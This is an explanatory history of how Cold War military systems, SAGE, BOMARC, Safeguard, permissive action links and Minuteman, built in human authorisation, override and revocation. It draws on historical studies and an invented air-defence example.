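# How Military and Intelligence Systems Built In Human Authorisation, Override and Revocation

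## What authorisation, override and revocation mean in an automated system

Since the 1950s, armed forces and intelligence agencies have given machines work that people used to do by hand, such as tracking aircraft, launching missiles and searching telephone records. Mostly they wanted a person to make the final decision, so they built in, or at least ordered, some form of human permission before the machine acted and some way of stopping the machine or taking the permission back.

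A system's tasking is what the people responsible for it have told it to do, including limits on targets, place, time and method. Authorisation is the permission it needs before it may take an action. An override is a human command that stops or changes an action that has begun or is about to begin, while revocation withdraws the permission itself. If an officer overrides one launch but the permission behind it still stands, the system will launch again at the next target that fits. Air-defence crews use "hold fire" to mean an order or control that stops a weapon from engaging a target, and it matters whether this covers one target or all of them.

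### Programs that follow fixed rules

The early systems applied conditions that people had written down. The computer compared these conditions with input from a radar or a keyboard, and the same inputs always produced the same output. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the word "automated" for such systems, whose prescriptive rules allow no deviation. In machine learning, which is now common in artificial intelligence, engineers train a statistical model on large amounts of data until it gives useful output on new cases, instead of writing the rules themselves.

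Operators of Aegis, the air-defence system on many US warships, enter rules as "if-then" statements that sort radar contacts by range, speed, altitude and the reply to a friend-or-foe query, as *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes. Some homing weapons instead compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021).

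A fixed rule can still surprise the people who wrote it. Automated machines "do precisely what they are programmed to do" (Scharre 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*), but nobody can test a large program against every situation it will meet. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computer systems all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew the line existed, but their testing had not caught what the software would do there.

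### An invented air-defence rule

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield, and its officers want it to shoot down attacking missiles. Its program launches an interceptor at any radar contact that flies faster than 200 metres per second (720 km/h), is less than 40 km away, and sends no friendly signal when the battery queries it. The signal is a code sent by a transponder, a radio set that answers the query. Three objects now cross the 40 km line, all heading straight for the battery.

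| Object | Speed | Friendly signal | Program's output | What the officers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile missile | 300 m/s | None | Launch | Launch |
| Airliner | 240 m/s | None: its civil transponder does not send the military code | Launch | No launch |
| Friendly jet | 280 m/s | None: its transponder has failed | Launch | No launch |

The program has no input that separates the three. A threshold of 260 m/s would spare the airliner, but it would also let through a hostile missile that cruises at 250, and the battery would still shoot down the friendly jet. Asking a person first helps only if that person has information the program lacks. An operator who sees only the program's three inputs, a speed, a range and a missing friendly code, will probably reach the same answer, though a flight plan or a radio call to the pilot might change it.

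### Four questions about permission

To find out how far people controlled a system like this, one has to ask:

1. Who or what grants permission?
2. What may the machine then do alone?
3. By which channel, and how fast, can people withdraw the permission?
4. What does the machine do when that channel fails?

Authorisation can be per-action, where an officer approves each launch, shot or query separately, or standing, where someone approves in advance every case that will meet stated conditions. The CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of 1979, is a very clear example of standing authorisation. According to Work, once its crew had anchored and activated it, the mine listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo with no further human involvement.

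The argument for standing authorisation is largely that an officer may have too little time to approve each shot. Suppose the battery must hit an incoming missile at least 5 km out, with interceptors that fly at 1,000 m/s. A missile at 300 m/s takes about 117 seconds to get from 40 km to 5 km, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach the same point, so an officer has about 112 seconds to approve the shot. Against a missile at 900 m/s, the officer has 34 seconds. If eight of these faster missiles arrive together, the officer has about 4 seconds for each. Work gives much the same reason for the automatic modes of real air-defence systems, which exist for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators.

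Wood (2026) argues that limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate are a form of control, even if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards. He rejects the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that permission given in advance is not control and that a person must be able to watch and intervene throughout. He compares the limits to an office thermostat that its owner can set only early in the morning. If a sick colleague comes by later and finds the room too cold, the owner has been forgetful, but the thermostat was under the owner's control all along. That seems right as far as responsibility goes, but the owner still cannot revoke the setting to help the colleague until the next morning.

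Technical gates and procedural rules can both limit what a machine may do alone. A technical gate is a device or piece of software that must enable an action before it can take place, such as the keyed switch Montgomery describes on Aegis ships, which enables or disables the mechanism for launching missiles. A procedural rule is a limit that people have orders to observe but that the machine does not enforce. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a US colonel working on defences against small drones, who told reporters in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". The colonel was talking about orders, and the remark leaves open whether the equipment could have fired without a human.

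The battery example shows that an operator may have only seconds to withdraw authorisation. Suppose the program launches 10 seconds after the airliner crosses the line. The airliner is then 37.6 km away, and it and the interceptor close at 1,240 m/s, so they meet about 30 seconds later. The operator has 10 seconds to call hold fire, or about 40 if the interceptor can receive a command to destroy itself in flight. Scharre points out that a person's delay in responding includes the time needed to realise that something is wrong. He calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" when a self-driving car is travelling at highway speed with an inattentive driver.

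A communication channel for withdrawing authorisation also has drawbacks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Work reports that the Defense Department never fielded it because officials feared it would hit the wrong target as the search grew wider or longer. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the price and opened new vulnerabilities.

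Designers must decide in advance what a remotely controlled craft does when it stops receiving its controller's signals, a condition operators call lost link. The same problem arises with a missile battery that receives its permission to fire by cable. If that permission lapses unless headquarters renews it every 60 seconds, a cut cable disarms the battery within a minute, so an enemy can disarm it by cutting the cable. If permission instead stands until a stop order arrives, the same cut leaves the battery armed for as long as it has power and missiles. Neither rule is obviously right, and the designers' choice between them is good evidence of which failure they feared more.

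### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary. A review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965, which DiNapoli cites, divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied a three-part version to weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon does this under an operator who can override it, and out of the loop if it needs no human input at all. (The official US term "autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with none.)

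The labels mark a real difference, which Scharre ties to the time between a failure and its correction. A machine that stops and waits for approval does less damage before somebody notices than one that carries on until somebody interrupts it. But which label applies depends heavily on what one counts as part of the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that calculates its own course to the target. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to release the missile, but not if it covers only the choice of course. The same ambiguity applies to the invented battery, where the officer who switches it on at the start of the watch is in one loop and the operator who can press the hold-fire button is on another.

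DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, adds that the labels set no standard for what the human has to do. His example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that some writers class the human as out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* likewise treats a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is limited enough. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, goes further and suggests that a person on the loop will almost never be able to pause, question and stop the machine. That is probably too strong for slow systems, but it looks about right for the battery, with its 10 seconds.

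The labels leave the four questions mostly unanswered. "In the loop" means that a person must consent, but it doesn't specify whether the machine could act without that consent or what the person knows when giving it. "On the loop" means that a person can override the system, but not how many seconds they have to do so or whether the override also cancels permission for the next shot. None of the labels specifies what happens if the communications cable is cut.

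### Four ways of acting outside tasking

A system acts outside its tasking when it does something the people responsible did not ask for or had ruled out. The battery can do this in four ways, each with its own remedy.

A rule may permit something that the people who wrote it did not intend. In the airliner example, the radar and the program both worked, but the officers who wrote "faster than 200 m/s" were thinking of missiles. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) saw this danger in machines that learn strategy from war games. If the rules for victory do not match what a country wants, he wrote in a passage quoted in a LessWrong post on the paper, the machine may well find a policy that earns a "nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its own survival. A hold-fire button may save one airliner, but the rule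 will still permit attacks on others until someone corrects it.

People may also state a limit that nothing enforces. Suppose the officers forbid launches into a civil air corridor between two compass bearings and put the order in the watch handbook, but the program contains no condition about bearing. An airliner in the corridor meets all three conditions, and its safety depends on an operator remembering the handbook within 10 seconds. The officers foresaw this case but lacked a technical gate, such as a fourth condition in the program or a stop that blocks the launcher from firing on those bearings.

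An automated system can keep acting after its permission has ended. Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon and headquarters sends an order to hold fire, but the cable is down. A battery designed to stay armed until it receives such an order still launches at 12:05. An interceptor already in the air at noon poses the same problem on a smaller scale, as would a sea mine that no signal can reach after an armistice. Permission that expires automatically would deal with the battery and the mine, but stopping the interceptor requires a command that works in flight.

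Finally, a fault or a false input can trigger the action, as with the friendly jet and its dead transponder. UNIDIR, following the Pentagon's definition of failure, lists human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, jamming and deliberate deception by an enemy among the causes, and notes that a failed system may well keep running but behave very differently. Montgomery points out that radars also report false contacts when the atmosphere is turbulent or a coastline clutters the picture. If such a fault fills the battery's screen with false tracks and the battery launches an interceptor every 5 seconds, an operator who needs 22 seconds to understand what is happening and press hold fire will stop it only after five launches. Scharre also worries that identical systems share their flaws, so ten batteries running the same program in the same bad weather would launch fifty interceptors.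 The usual remedies are a second, independent source of identification and a faster way to stop the system.

None of the four requires a machine with aims of its own. A battery that hit the airliner or went on fighting after noon would be running its program on the inputs it had. Wood says that such systems execute processes and are not agents, and warns that words like "decide" suggest otherwise. Scharre's list of reasons why an autonomous system might start to behave inappropriately includes software bugs, changed surroundings, hacking and human error, but no motive on the machine's part.

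## SAGE, BOMARC and Safeguard, the first computer-directed air defences

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force needed a way to stop bombers along a very long border, where even a few getting through would have been catastrophic. It chose SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computers that gathered radar reports and helped officers direct fighters and missiles. The first parts went into service in mid-1958, according to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968). MITRE, an engineering company that worked on the network, counted hundreds of radars and 24 direction centres at its full size.

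A direction centre was a four-storey concrete blockhouse from which the Air Force defended one region, or sector. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's engineers, describes a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and an identical one beside it for round-the-clock operation. More than 100 officers and airmen worked in the building, most of them at consoles wired to the computer.

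### One interception through SAGE

The Air Force explained the system to the public in a film, *In Your Defense*, which opens the lecture transcript in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998). The film is publicity, and its one interception goes perfectly, but it shows which officer was supposed to make each decision. The table combines the film's account with that of the engineers' paper.

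| Step | What the computer did | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Turned reports from many radars into tracks, each with a position and a velocity | Tracking operators watched all traffic and passed on unidentified tracks |
| Identification | Processed the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft | Identification operators decided whether the track was hostile |
| Assessment | Displayed the track and the state of missiles, fighters and airbases | The Senior Director and Senior Weapons Director sized up the threat, and a Weapons Director took over the track |
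| Choice of weapon | Displayed predicted interception points | The Weapons Director decided to send fighters and gave an Intercept Director control of them |
| Guidance | Sent steering signals to the fighters by radio data link | The Intercept Director supervised |
| Attack | Nothing | The fighter crews locked on and fired |
| Return | Guided the fighters home | The Intercept Director supervised |

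According to this account, someone had to act at each stage of an interception (identification, the choice of weapon and the attack) for it to continue. This is per-action authorisation, and several people had to give it in turn. The fighter crew came last and could break off if what they saw did not match what they had been told from the ground.

Everett and his co-authors gave a practical reason for keeping people in these places. They wrote that some tasks were still "better performed by the man", and that the most important were tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. Because this argument rests on ability, it gets weaker as computers get better. The engineers did not argue that some officer must answer for every shot, which would be a reason to keep people however good the computer was.

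Operators at the console picked out an aircraft on the screen with a light gun, a hand-held pointer they used to assign identification numbers, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. They entered commands with push buttons. The computer read the buttons every few seconds and redrew the displays every two and a half seconds. This delay hardly mattered, because a bomber flying at 250 metres per second (900 km/h) covers only about 600 metres between redraws. The computer could also reject a command, and a small second screen then showed the operator why.

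The operators' control was limited more by what they knew. Each saw a picture that the computer had filtered for their job. An identification operator could compare a track with flight plans, which is more than the operator of the invented battery could do, but most of this information had passed through the same computer. If a clerk had failed to enter an airliner's flight plan, the track would have looked suspicious to both the program and the person checking it. SAGE operators did have telephones, and a call might have settled the matter.

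People also set how much the computer did alone. *SAGE Programming Agency* (1971) describes the air-defence program's many subprograms as running automatically or semi-automatically, depending on switches that the operators set. The table therefore shows how the Air Force meant to use SAGE, not the limits of what the computer could do by itself.

Crews at the long-range radar sites ran the air battle until SAGE moved that responsibility to the direction centres, which made each centre a very attractive target. The Air Force later installed smaller computers at some radar sites to take over if a direction centre was lost, a system called Back-Up Interceptor Control (BUIC). Such a back-up keeps the defence going, but an order to stop then has to reach whichever site has taken over.

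### How a BOMARC got permission to launch

BOMARC was a pilotless supersonic aircraft with a nuclear warhead, which SAGE could send in place of a fighter to attack a bomber. Nuclear warheads were attractive because their large blast made up for imperfect aim, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Boeing, which built BOMARC, had been developing its own ground control system, but in the summer of 1953 the Air Force decided that SAGE would control the missile. Boeing objected that it was "exceedingly imprudent" to drop equipment that would probably work when the substitute might not be ready. Boeing's equipment served as a stopgap until SAGE was running, according to Air Defense Command's history of the missile.

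The main source on BOMARC's controls is Ray's *BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, a once-secret study he wrote for the same command. The missile came in two models. The CIM-10A had a range of 230 nautical miles (about 430 km) and could launch within two minutes. The CIM-10B had a range of 420 nautical miles (about 780 km) and could launch within 30 seconds. Most sites had 28 missiles, each lying flat in its own concrete shelter with the warhead already fitted.

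A launch was supposed to need deliberate action in two places, the missile site and the SAGE direction centre. At the direction centre, only the Senior Director and the Senior Weapons Director could reach the special BOMARC switches, and one of the two had to operate a switch before a missile could launch. A mechanical guard with a safety seal covered each switch. The first safety rules forbade anyone to break the seal below maximum readiness. That made it impossible to test the whole chain, so the Defense Department amended the rules in 1961 to let officers use the switch in a readiness check, provided technicians had first made the missile inert.

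The sequence after that was automatic. The shelter roof parted, a mechanical arm raised the missile and released it, and the missile stood upright until SAGE sent the lift-off signal. A rocket carried it up, two ramjet engines took over, and the direction centre steered it by data link. According to Maloney (2014), in *Secrets of the BOMARC*, SAGE guided the missile to a box of airspace, where the missile's own radar switched on and searched for the target. The warhead armed itself in this last phase and exploded when a fuse detected that the target was close enough.

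BOMARC carried no crew who could look at the target and break off the attack. The last human authorisation came before launch, from people who might be hundreds of kilometres away and relied only on the computer's picture.

### What the 1962 safety survey found

In January 1962 an Air Force team surveyed the safety of the CIM-10B missile at Langley, Virginia. It found that a disturbed or disloyal person who knew the system might be able to launch a missile alone, from either the operations centre at the missile site or the SAGE direction centre. One of several methods was to write a false track, already marked as hostile, onto certain computer tapes.

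The forged track would have passed the identification step in the table, because the program could not distinguish a track that an officer had judged hostile from one that was merely labelled hostile. The computer would have processed the false input correctly, and a nuclear missile would have left its shelter.

The two-place requirement turned out to be partly a procedural rule. The regulations for the CIM-10B, like those for the CIM-10A, required coordinated action at two sites, but the CIM-10B's circuits did not enforce this. The Air Force first responded with more procedural rules. It ordered that two knowledgeable people be present whenever anyone worked on the vulnerable equipment at the missile site, then set up strict inspection and storage of the tapes. At the end of 1962, the Air Force's nuclear safety group concluded that the firing circuit itself had to change so that nobody could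 launch a CIM-10B without a deliberate manual action at both ends.

In July 1963 Air Defense Command adopted a fix, a blank telephone plug that crews pushed into the socket through which the missile site received its launch data. The plug blocked the circuit until somebody pulled it out. A red fabric streamer at least ten inches long hung from it so that anyone could see whether it was in place. The site's duty officer was to remove the plug only on a proper instruction from the direction centre.

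This was a crude technical gate. It failed safe, since a site that received no order stayed blocked, and it cost almost nothing. It came a year and a half after the survey, with the Cuban missile crisis in between. Ray does not record whether the duty officer had to put the plug back between launches. If not, the site gave a single standing permission, and only the direction centre still chose individual targets.

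The procedural rules had a mixed record. Ray lists 34 nuclear inspections of BOMARC squadrons from 1961 to 1963, five of which ended in an unsatisfactory rating. In November 1961 inspectors found six shelters at Suffolk County, New York, without a working intruder alarm. At Langley in September 1962, eight months after the survey at the same base, uncertified crew members were fitting and removing warheads. The squadrons passed their re-inspections within about six weeks, but each lapse had continued until an inspection found it.

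### Missiles that moved without an order

SAGE veterans have told stories of BOMARCs that nearly launched by mistake. Ray is a more reliable source because he worked from the accident messages of the time. He records no accidental launches, but he does record several occasions when a missile began part of the launch sequence without an order.

| Date | Base | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
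| 1 May, 24 May, 30 July and 30 September 1960 | Ray names none | Four shelter roofs opened and missiles with warheads rose upright | Mostly corroded plugs and jacks that short-circuited |
| July 1961 | Suffolk County | A missile in ready storage rose | Water in the electrical connections |
| 30 January 1962 | Langley | A CIM-10B rose to 60 or 70 degrees during a check and hit nearby equipment | A circuit malfunction |
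| 27 December 1962 | McGuire, New Jersey | On a missile with its warhead fitted, a small explosive charge fired and the launch timer ran down to two seconds before zero | Ray gives none |
| 16 June 1963 | Suffolk County | The flares that light the ramjets ignited on a missile with a warhead | A short circuit from a corroded connection |

The December 1962 case looks the most alarming, but a timer near zero did not mean the launch order was complete, and Ray does not explain how close the missile came to launching. A raised missile still needed a lift-off signal. As a separate protection, the warhead's arming system could not act until the missile had launched properly and flown a certain distance.

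These faults bypassed the chain of permission. The sealed switch at the direction centre controlled which signals went down the line, but it could not stop water from producing a current at the far end. Technicians replaced corroded parts on site, and after the Langley incident Air Defense Command ordered crews to depressurise a shelter's hydraulic system before running that check.

Ray counts 133 mishaps involving test and armed missiles: 48 in 1960, 54 in 1961, 17 in 1962 and 14 in 1963. He attributes 88 to equipment and 45 to people. He presents the decline as proof that the safety programme worked. The programme probably contributed, but the crews had also gained experience, and the newer CIM-10B had entered service.

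In the worst accident, on 7 June 1960, a helium tank burst at McGuire, and the fire destroyed a missile and its warhead without a nuclear explosion. It had nothing to do with commands. The Air Force then halved the helium pressure in all its CIM-10As, which kept them off two-minute alert for more than a year. The Air Force seems to have accepted this large loss of readiness for the sake of safety without much hesitation.

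### Canada and the question of recall

Two of the BOMARC sites were in Canada, at North Bay in Ontario and La Macaza in Quebec. For years the Canadian government refused to have nuclear warheads there. It agreed in October 1963, on condition that the United States kept control of the warheads.

This added guards from a second country. Canadian crews loaded the warhead into the missile and removed it, but no Canadian could enter the building where Americans maintained it. Maloney, who interviewed former Canadian crew members, writes that American custodians held the key to each shelter's access door. Nobody could be inside alone. The locked door limited who could touch a weapon, but it would not have stopped a launch, because the missile left through the shelter roof on an electrical signal. Maloney does not explain how an American officer could have blocked a launch.

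The Canadian government also had to consider where the warheads would go off, because even a successful interception would have meant a nuclear explosion of several kilotons over someone's territory. Maloney writes that the prospect of American BOMARCs exploding over Canada was one reason the two sites were placed as far north as they were.

Ray describes BOMARC's safety devices at length but mentions no command to recall or destroy a missile in flight. At its cruising speed of 2.7 times the speed of sound, a CIM-10B took about 16 minutes to reach its full range, and SAGE was in contact with it for most of that time. Ray does describe a mechanism that destroyed the missile if it dropped below a set altitude, usually between 7,000 and 10,000 feet, to protect people on the ground from the blast.

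If the staff of a direction centre had decided to call off an interception, they could presumably have steered the missile away from every target until its fuel ran out, and the low-altitude mechanism might then have destroyed it. This would have been an improvised override, and Ray mentions no rule or control that provided for it. A fighter was much easier to call back because its pilot, reached over the same radio link, could understand a new order that nobody had programmed in advance.

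### Safeguard's chain of release

By the time SAGE was complete, in 1963, long-range missiles had overtaken bombers as the main threat. Safeguard was the US Army's defence against them. It had a long-range radar to detect incoming warheads, a second radar to guide the interceptors, and two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor, Spartan for use above the atmosphere and Sprint within it. Engineers wrote the first version of the headquarters software for four sites, but the Army deployed the system at only one, near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The headquarters was in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, next to the operations centre of the general who commanded the air defence of the continental United States.

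Bell Laboratories, which designed the system, wrote a history of the project with separate chapters on the headquarters, *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, and on the computers, *Data Processing System*. They show a chain with these links:

1. The President, or whoever held the President's powers, authorised the use of nuclear weapons.
2. Officers in the operations centre entered this authority with two controllers, which sent a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority.
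3. The headquarters computer received the message through one specially designated connection and sent it on to Grand Forks.
4. Equipment at Grand Forks decoded it, lit up status displays and informed the battle software.
5. A separate coded message moved an electromechanical switch in each missile's cell to "enabled".

The last step made the chain much harder to bypass than BOMARC's. In its safe position, the switch in the cell cut the charging and trigger circuits of the missile's firing unit, along with one of the signals in the launch order. Even if the battle software had malfunctioned and ordered a launch, the current would not have reached the firing unit. This arrangement resembled the coded locks that the United States was fitting to nuclear weapons in the same years. In 1962 a forged track on a tape could launch a CIM-10B, but under this system it could not have launched a missile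 without the enabling code.

Safeguard was designed so that the equipment used to grant release authority could also withdraw it. Controllers in the operations centre could send a message revoking the authority, and an order could return the switches in the missile cells to safe, physically breaking the firing circuit. Ray mentions no comparable mechanism for BOMARC.

To test Safeguard realistically, engineers split the Grand Forks computer in two. One half fed simulated warheads to the other, which ran the real battle software and reacted as it would in a war. During the exercise, a special unit cut every command path to the missile launch stations, so the missiles themselves did not have to be disabled. BOMARC crews had disabled the missile before operating the real switch, which made safety depend on someone preparing each missile correctly.

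### What Safeguard's officers could still do

Once the authority had been entered, the computers could run the battle. They identified and tracked the incoming warheads, allocated interceptors, calculated the intercept points, and issued the orders to launch and steer the interceptors. Bell's engineers described the display consoles as the means of "monitoring of automatic operation, and manual control, if required".

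Under this manual control, the commander in Cheyenne Mountain could order Hold Fire for all the Spartans. He also had a control called Nuclear Enable Inhibit, which, judging by its name, prevented the warheads from being enabled. For a single target he could choose Hold Fire, Cease Engage or Force Intercept. Force Intercept presumably made the system attack a target it would otherwise have left alone. His Tactical Director had similar controls and could also change how the system allocated its missiles.

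According to the chapter on the headquarters, the Tactical Director controlled both "the launch and burst of individual missiles". If that is right, an officer could keep a warhead from exploding after the interceptor had left the ground. Ray never mentions this kind of in-flight override for BOMARC. However, Bell's engineers did not define the three commands, so it is unclear which of them would have prevented the explosion.

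In the normal course of a battle, the Bell history supports the view that SAGE needed a human decision for each interception, while Safeguard needed only one earlier release. No fighter would have taken off if every officer in a SAGE direction centre had stopped operating the consoles, but Safeguard's computers would apparently have gone on launching if its officers had done so after the release. Safeguard's officers could still veto each target, but the system no longer needed their consent. The Navy later adopted the same arrangement in the automatic firing modes of its ships.

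A console switch called Hostile Identification Enable makes this slightly less certain. The software stored its setting alongside the nuclear authority. The name suggests that the computers could not treat an object as hostile until an officer had allowed them to. If so, people had to give two standing permissions, one for the weapons and one for judging what to shoot at, but neither amounted to approving each shot.

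Speed was the main reason for the change. A warhead from a long-range missile arrives at roughly 7 km per second, so it covers 400 km in less than a minute. A bomber flying at 250 metres per second takes almost 27 minutes. The warhead would have moved more than 17 km between two refreshes of a SAGE display. Even if radar had detected it 3,000 km away, the officers would have had about seven minutes to confirm the attack, obtain the President's authority and fire, quite possibly against many warheads at once.

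Bell's engineers reported that the release had to be quicker than for any system the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Committee had previously reviewed. This is good evidence of time pressure, but it doesn't directly compare Safeguard with SAGE. The same passage compares Safeguard with earlier Army weapons, whose release officers stood close to the missiles. Remote release was new to the Army, but the Air Force's BOMARC already took its launch orders from a distant building and could launch within 30 seconds.

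The summary also slightly overstates human control over SAGE. An officer was supposed to decide on each interception, but until the Air Force installed the plug in 1963, one person with an altered tape might have launched a CIM-10B without any officer's approval. Safeguard required fewer human decisions, but its hardware enforced them better.

### When the headquarters or its links failed

The headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain had one computer processor and no spare. Bell's engineers considered this acceptable because the headquarters did not control the radars or the missiles in flight, so its loss would barely affect the defence. At Grand Forks, where the computers did control them, each type of unit had a spare that could take over at once.

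This meant that the consoles on which the commander could order Hold Fire depended on less reliable equipment than the missiles did. Officers at Grand Forks also had consoles and could probably have intervened. The designers had clearly worried more that the defence would fail to fire than that a commander would be unable to stop it, which is understandable for a system meant to be used once, for a few minutes, under nuclear attack.

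If the data link from the operations centre failed, an assistant at the headquarters could type in certain orders by hand. These probably did not include the nuclear authority, which had its own dedicated connection. Until engineers finished the data link that carried information back to the operations centre, staff there monitored the system largely through a television camera pointed at a status board.

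The switches in the missile cells matter most for revocation. A coded message set them to either enable or safe, and nothing in Bell's description suggests that an enabled switch returned to safe by itself after a time. If the link broke after the release, the missiles would probably have stayed enabled, and an order withdrawing the authority could not have reached them until somebody restored it.

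## Permissive action links and the Minuteman launch system

The coded switches in Safeguard's missile cells resembled a lock that American engineers had devised around 1960 for nuclear weapons in Europe. Until then the United States had relied mostly on American officers and guards to keep the weapons, including those meant for NATO allies' aircraft and missiles, and to release them only on orders from above.

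### Why Kennedy wanted more than custody

In December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured bases in Europe. Accounts of the trip are vague on details, but the members seem to have found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs, with a young sentry carrying a carbine as the only sign of American control.

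Their scientific adviser, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had recently heard about a possible remedy. Stevens (2001), who spent most of his career at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, describes its origin in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. Donald Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, had invented a switch that could solve a safety problem with nuclear demolition charges. A missile warhead can carry a sensor that keeps it inert until launch, but a demolition charge stays where soldiers put it, so there is no launch to detect. Wilkes's switch closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew realised that the same switch could keep a weapon inert until somebody with authority supplied the code.

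According to the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records declassified, President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements in Europe conformed to US law. His officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed person might fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

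On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM-160. It committed the government to buying "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The science adviser Jerome Wiesner had reviewed the options for him, and listed four things such a device might do, in order of technical difficulty:

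1. Stop one mentally disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized them.

Guards are a poor defence if one of them is disturbed or if the commander of a unit under fire wants to use its weapons, and a few guards cannot stop an army from seizing the weapons. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against disturbed individuals and would deter troops from acting without orders. Protection against seizure needed more research, which Kennedy ordered in the same memorandum.

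Kennedy had chosen the broadest of five programmes, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. Even the narrowest, for Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on some allied aircraft, would have taken until June 1963. The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, before the locks were ready. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had to rely on a procedural rule instead, and ordered the US commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiters there rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the locks top priority.

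Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the code at any level of command. They could hold it at a distant headquarters or give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would leave readiness and control the same as without a lock. Kennedy's memorandum deciding which weapons would get locks did not specify who would hold the codes.

### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded control inside a nuclear weapon or attached to it. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a crew must enter a code before the circuits that prepare the weapon for detonation will work, so the device allows authorised use and delays unauthorised use.

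Some PALs also limit the number of wrong codes. A bank card's four-digit number has 10,000 possibilities, and a thief with unlimited tries would eventually find the right one. If the bank blocks the card after three errors, the thief's chance is 3 in 10,000. A weapon with such a limit likewise becomes unusable after too many errors, so someone who seizes it cannot keep guessing until a code works. However, a frightened crew with a valid order could also make too many mistakes and lock the weapon.

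Command disable, by contrast, lets the people guarding a weapon disable critical parts of the warhead, for instance when an enemy is about to overrun them. In the early 1960s, their main option was to blow up the weapons in place. Stevens watched troops in Europe rehearse this and admired their efficiency, until he thought about the damage that destroying a whole store of warheads would do to everything around it. Command disable is a drastic form of revocation because it prevents both sides from using the weapon.

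The locks added to human custody rather than replacing it. According to the Defense Department's manual, American custodians in an allied unit under NATO kept the weapon until they had received one order and the allied forces had received another. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls", which seems fair.

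A PAL also does little to help a President withdraw an order. Stevens explains that Sandia kept its safety switches separate from its use-control switches because they ought to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, preferably after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, whereas a use-control switch should close as soon as practicable after a proper order, so that the unit is ready. If the President changes his mind after the weapon is unlocked but before it is used, a message must reach the crew, and the crew must obey it or lock the weapon again.

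### A Minuteman launch, step by step

Minuteman, a nuclear missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos, posed a different problem because a few officers could launch a great many missiles very quickly by remote control. No ally had custody of the missiles, and an enemy army was unlikely to capture silos in Montana.

In 1961, before the first missiles entered service, a committee under the engineer James Fletcher examined the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) records the committee's conclusion that the Pentagon's safety directive was inadequate for "highly automated" weapons. The committee wanted a separate launch enable system that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived. It also asked for research into how people in a confined space respond to repeated false alarms, and for a simple barrier to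 keep the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch. The summary does not explain the barrier, but presumably it would have made it harder for one officer to coerce the other.

Each underground launch control centre has a crew of two and normally controls ten missiles. Five centres make up a squadron with 50. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* and its longer historical study, the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, describe the launch procedure during the Cold War:

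1. A coded order arrives by radio. Only the President can authorise it. Both officers check it against authentication codes kept in the centre, and both must agree that it is genuine.
2. Each officer removes a personal padlock from a red steel box, and each takes one key.
3. The crew enables the missiles. In later years this has required an unlock code.
4. On the commander's count, the officers turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet (3.7 metres) apart, so one person cannot turn both.
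5. A second "vote" arrives from another launch control centre or from an airborne command post.
6. The silo doors open and the missiles leave. The crew's part takes less than five minutes, and the flight about half an hour.

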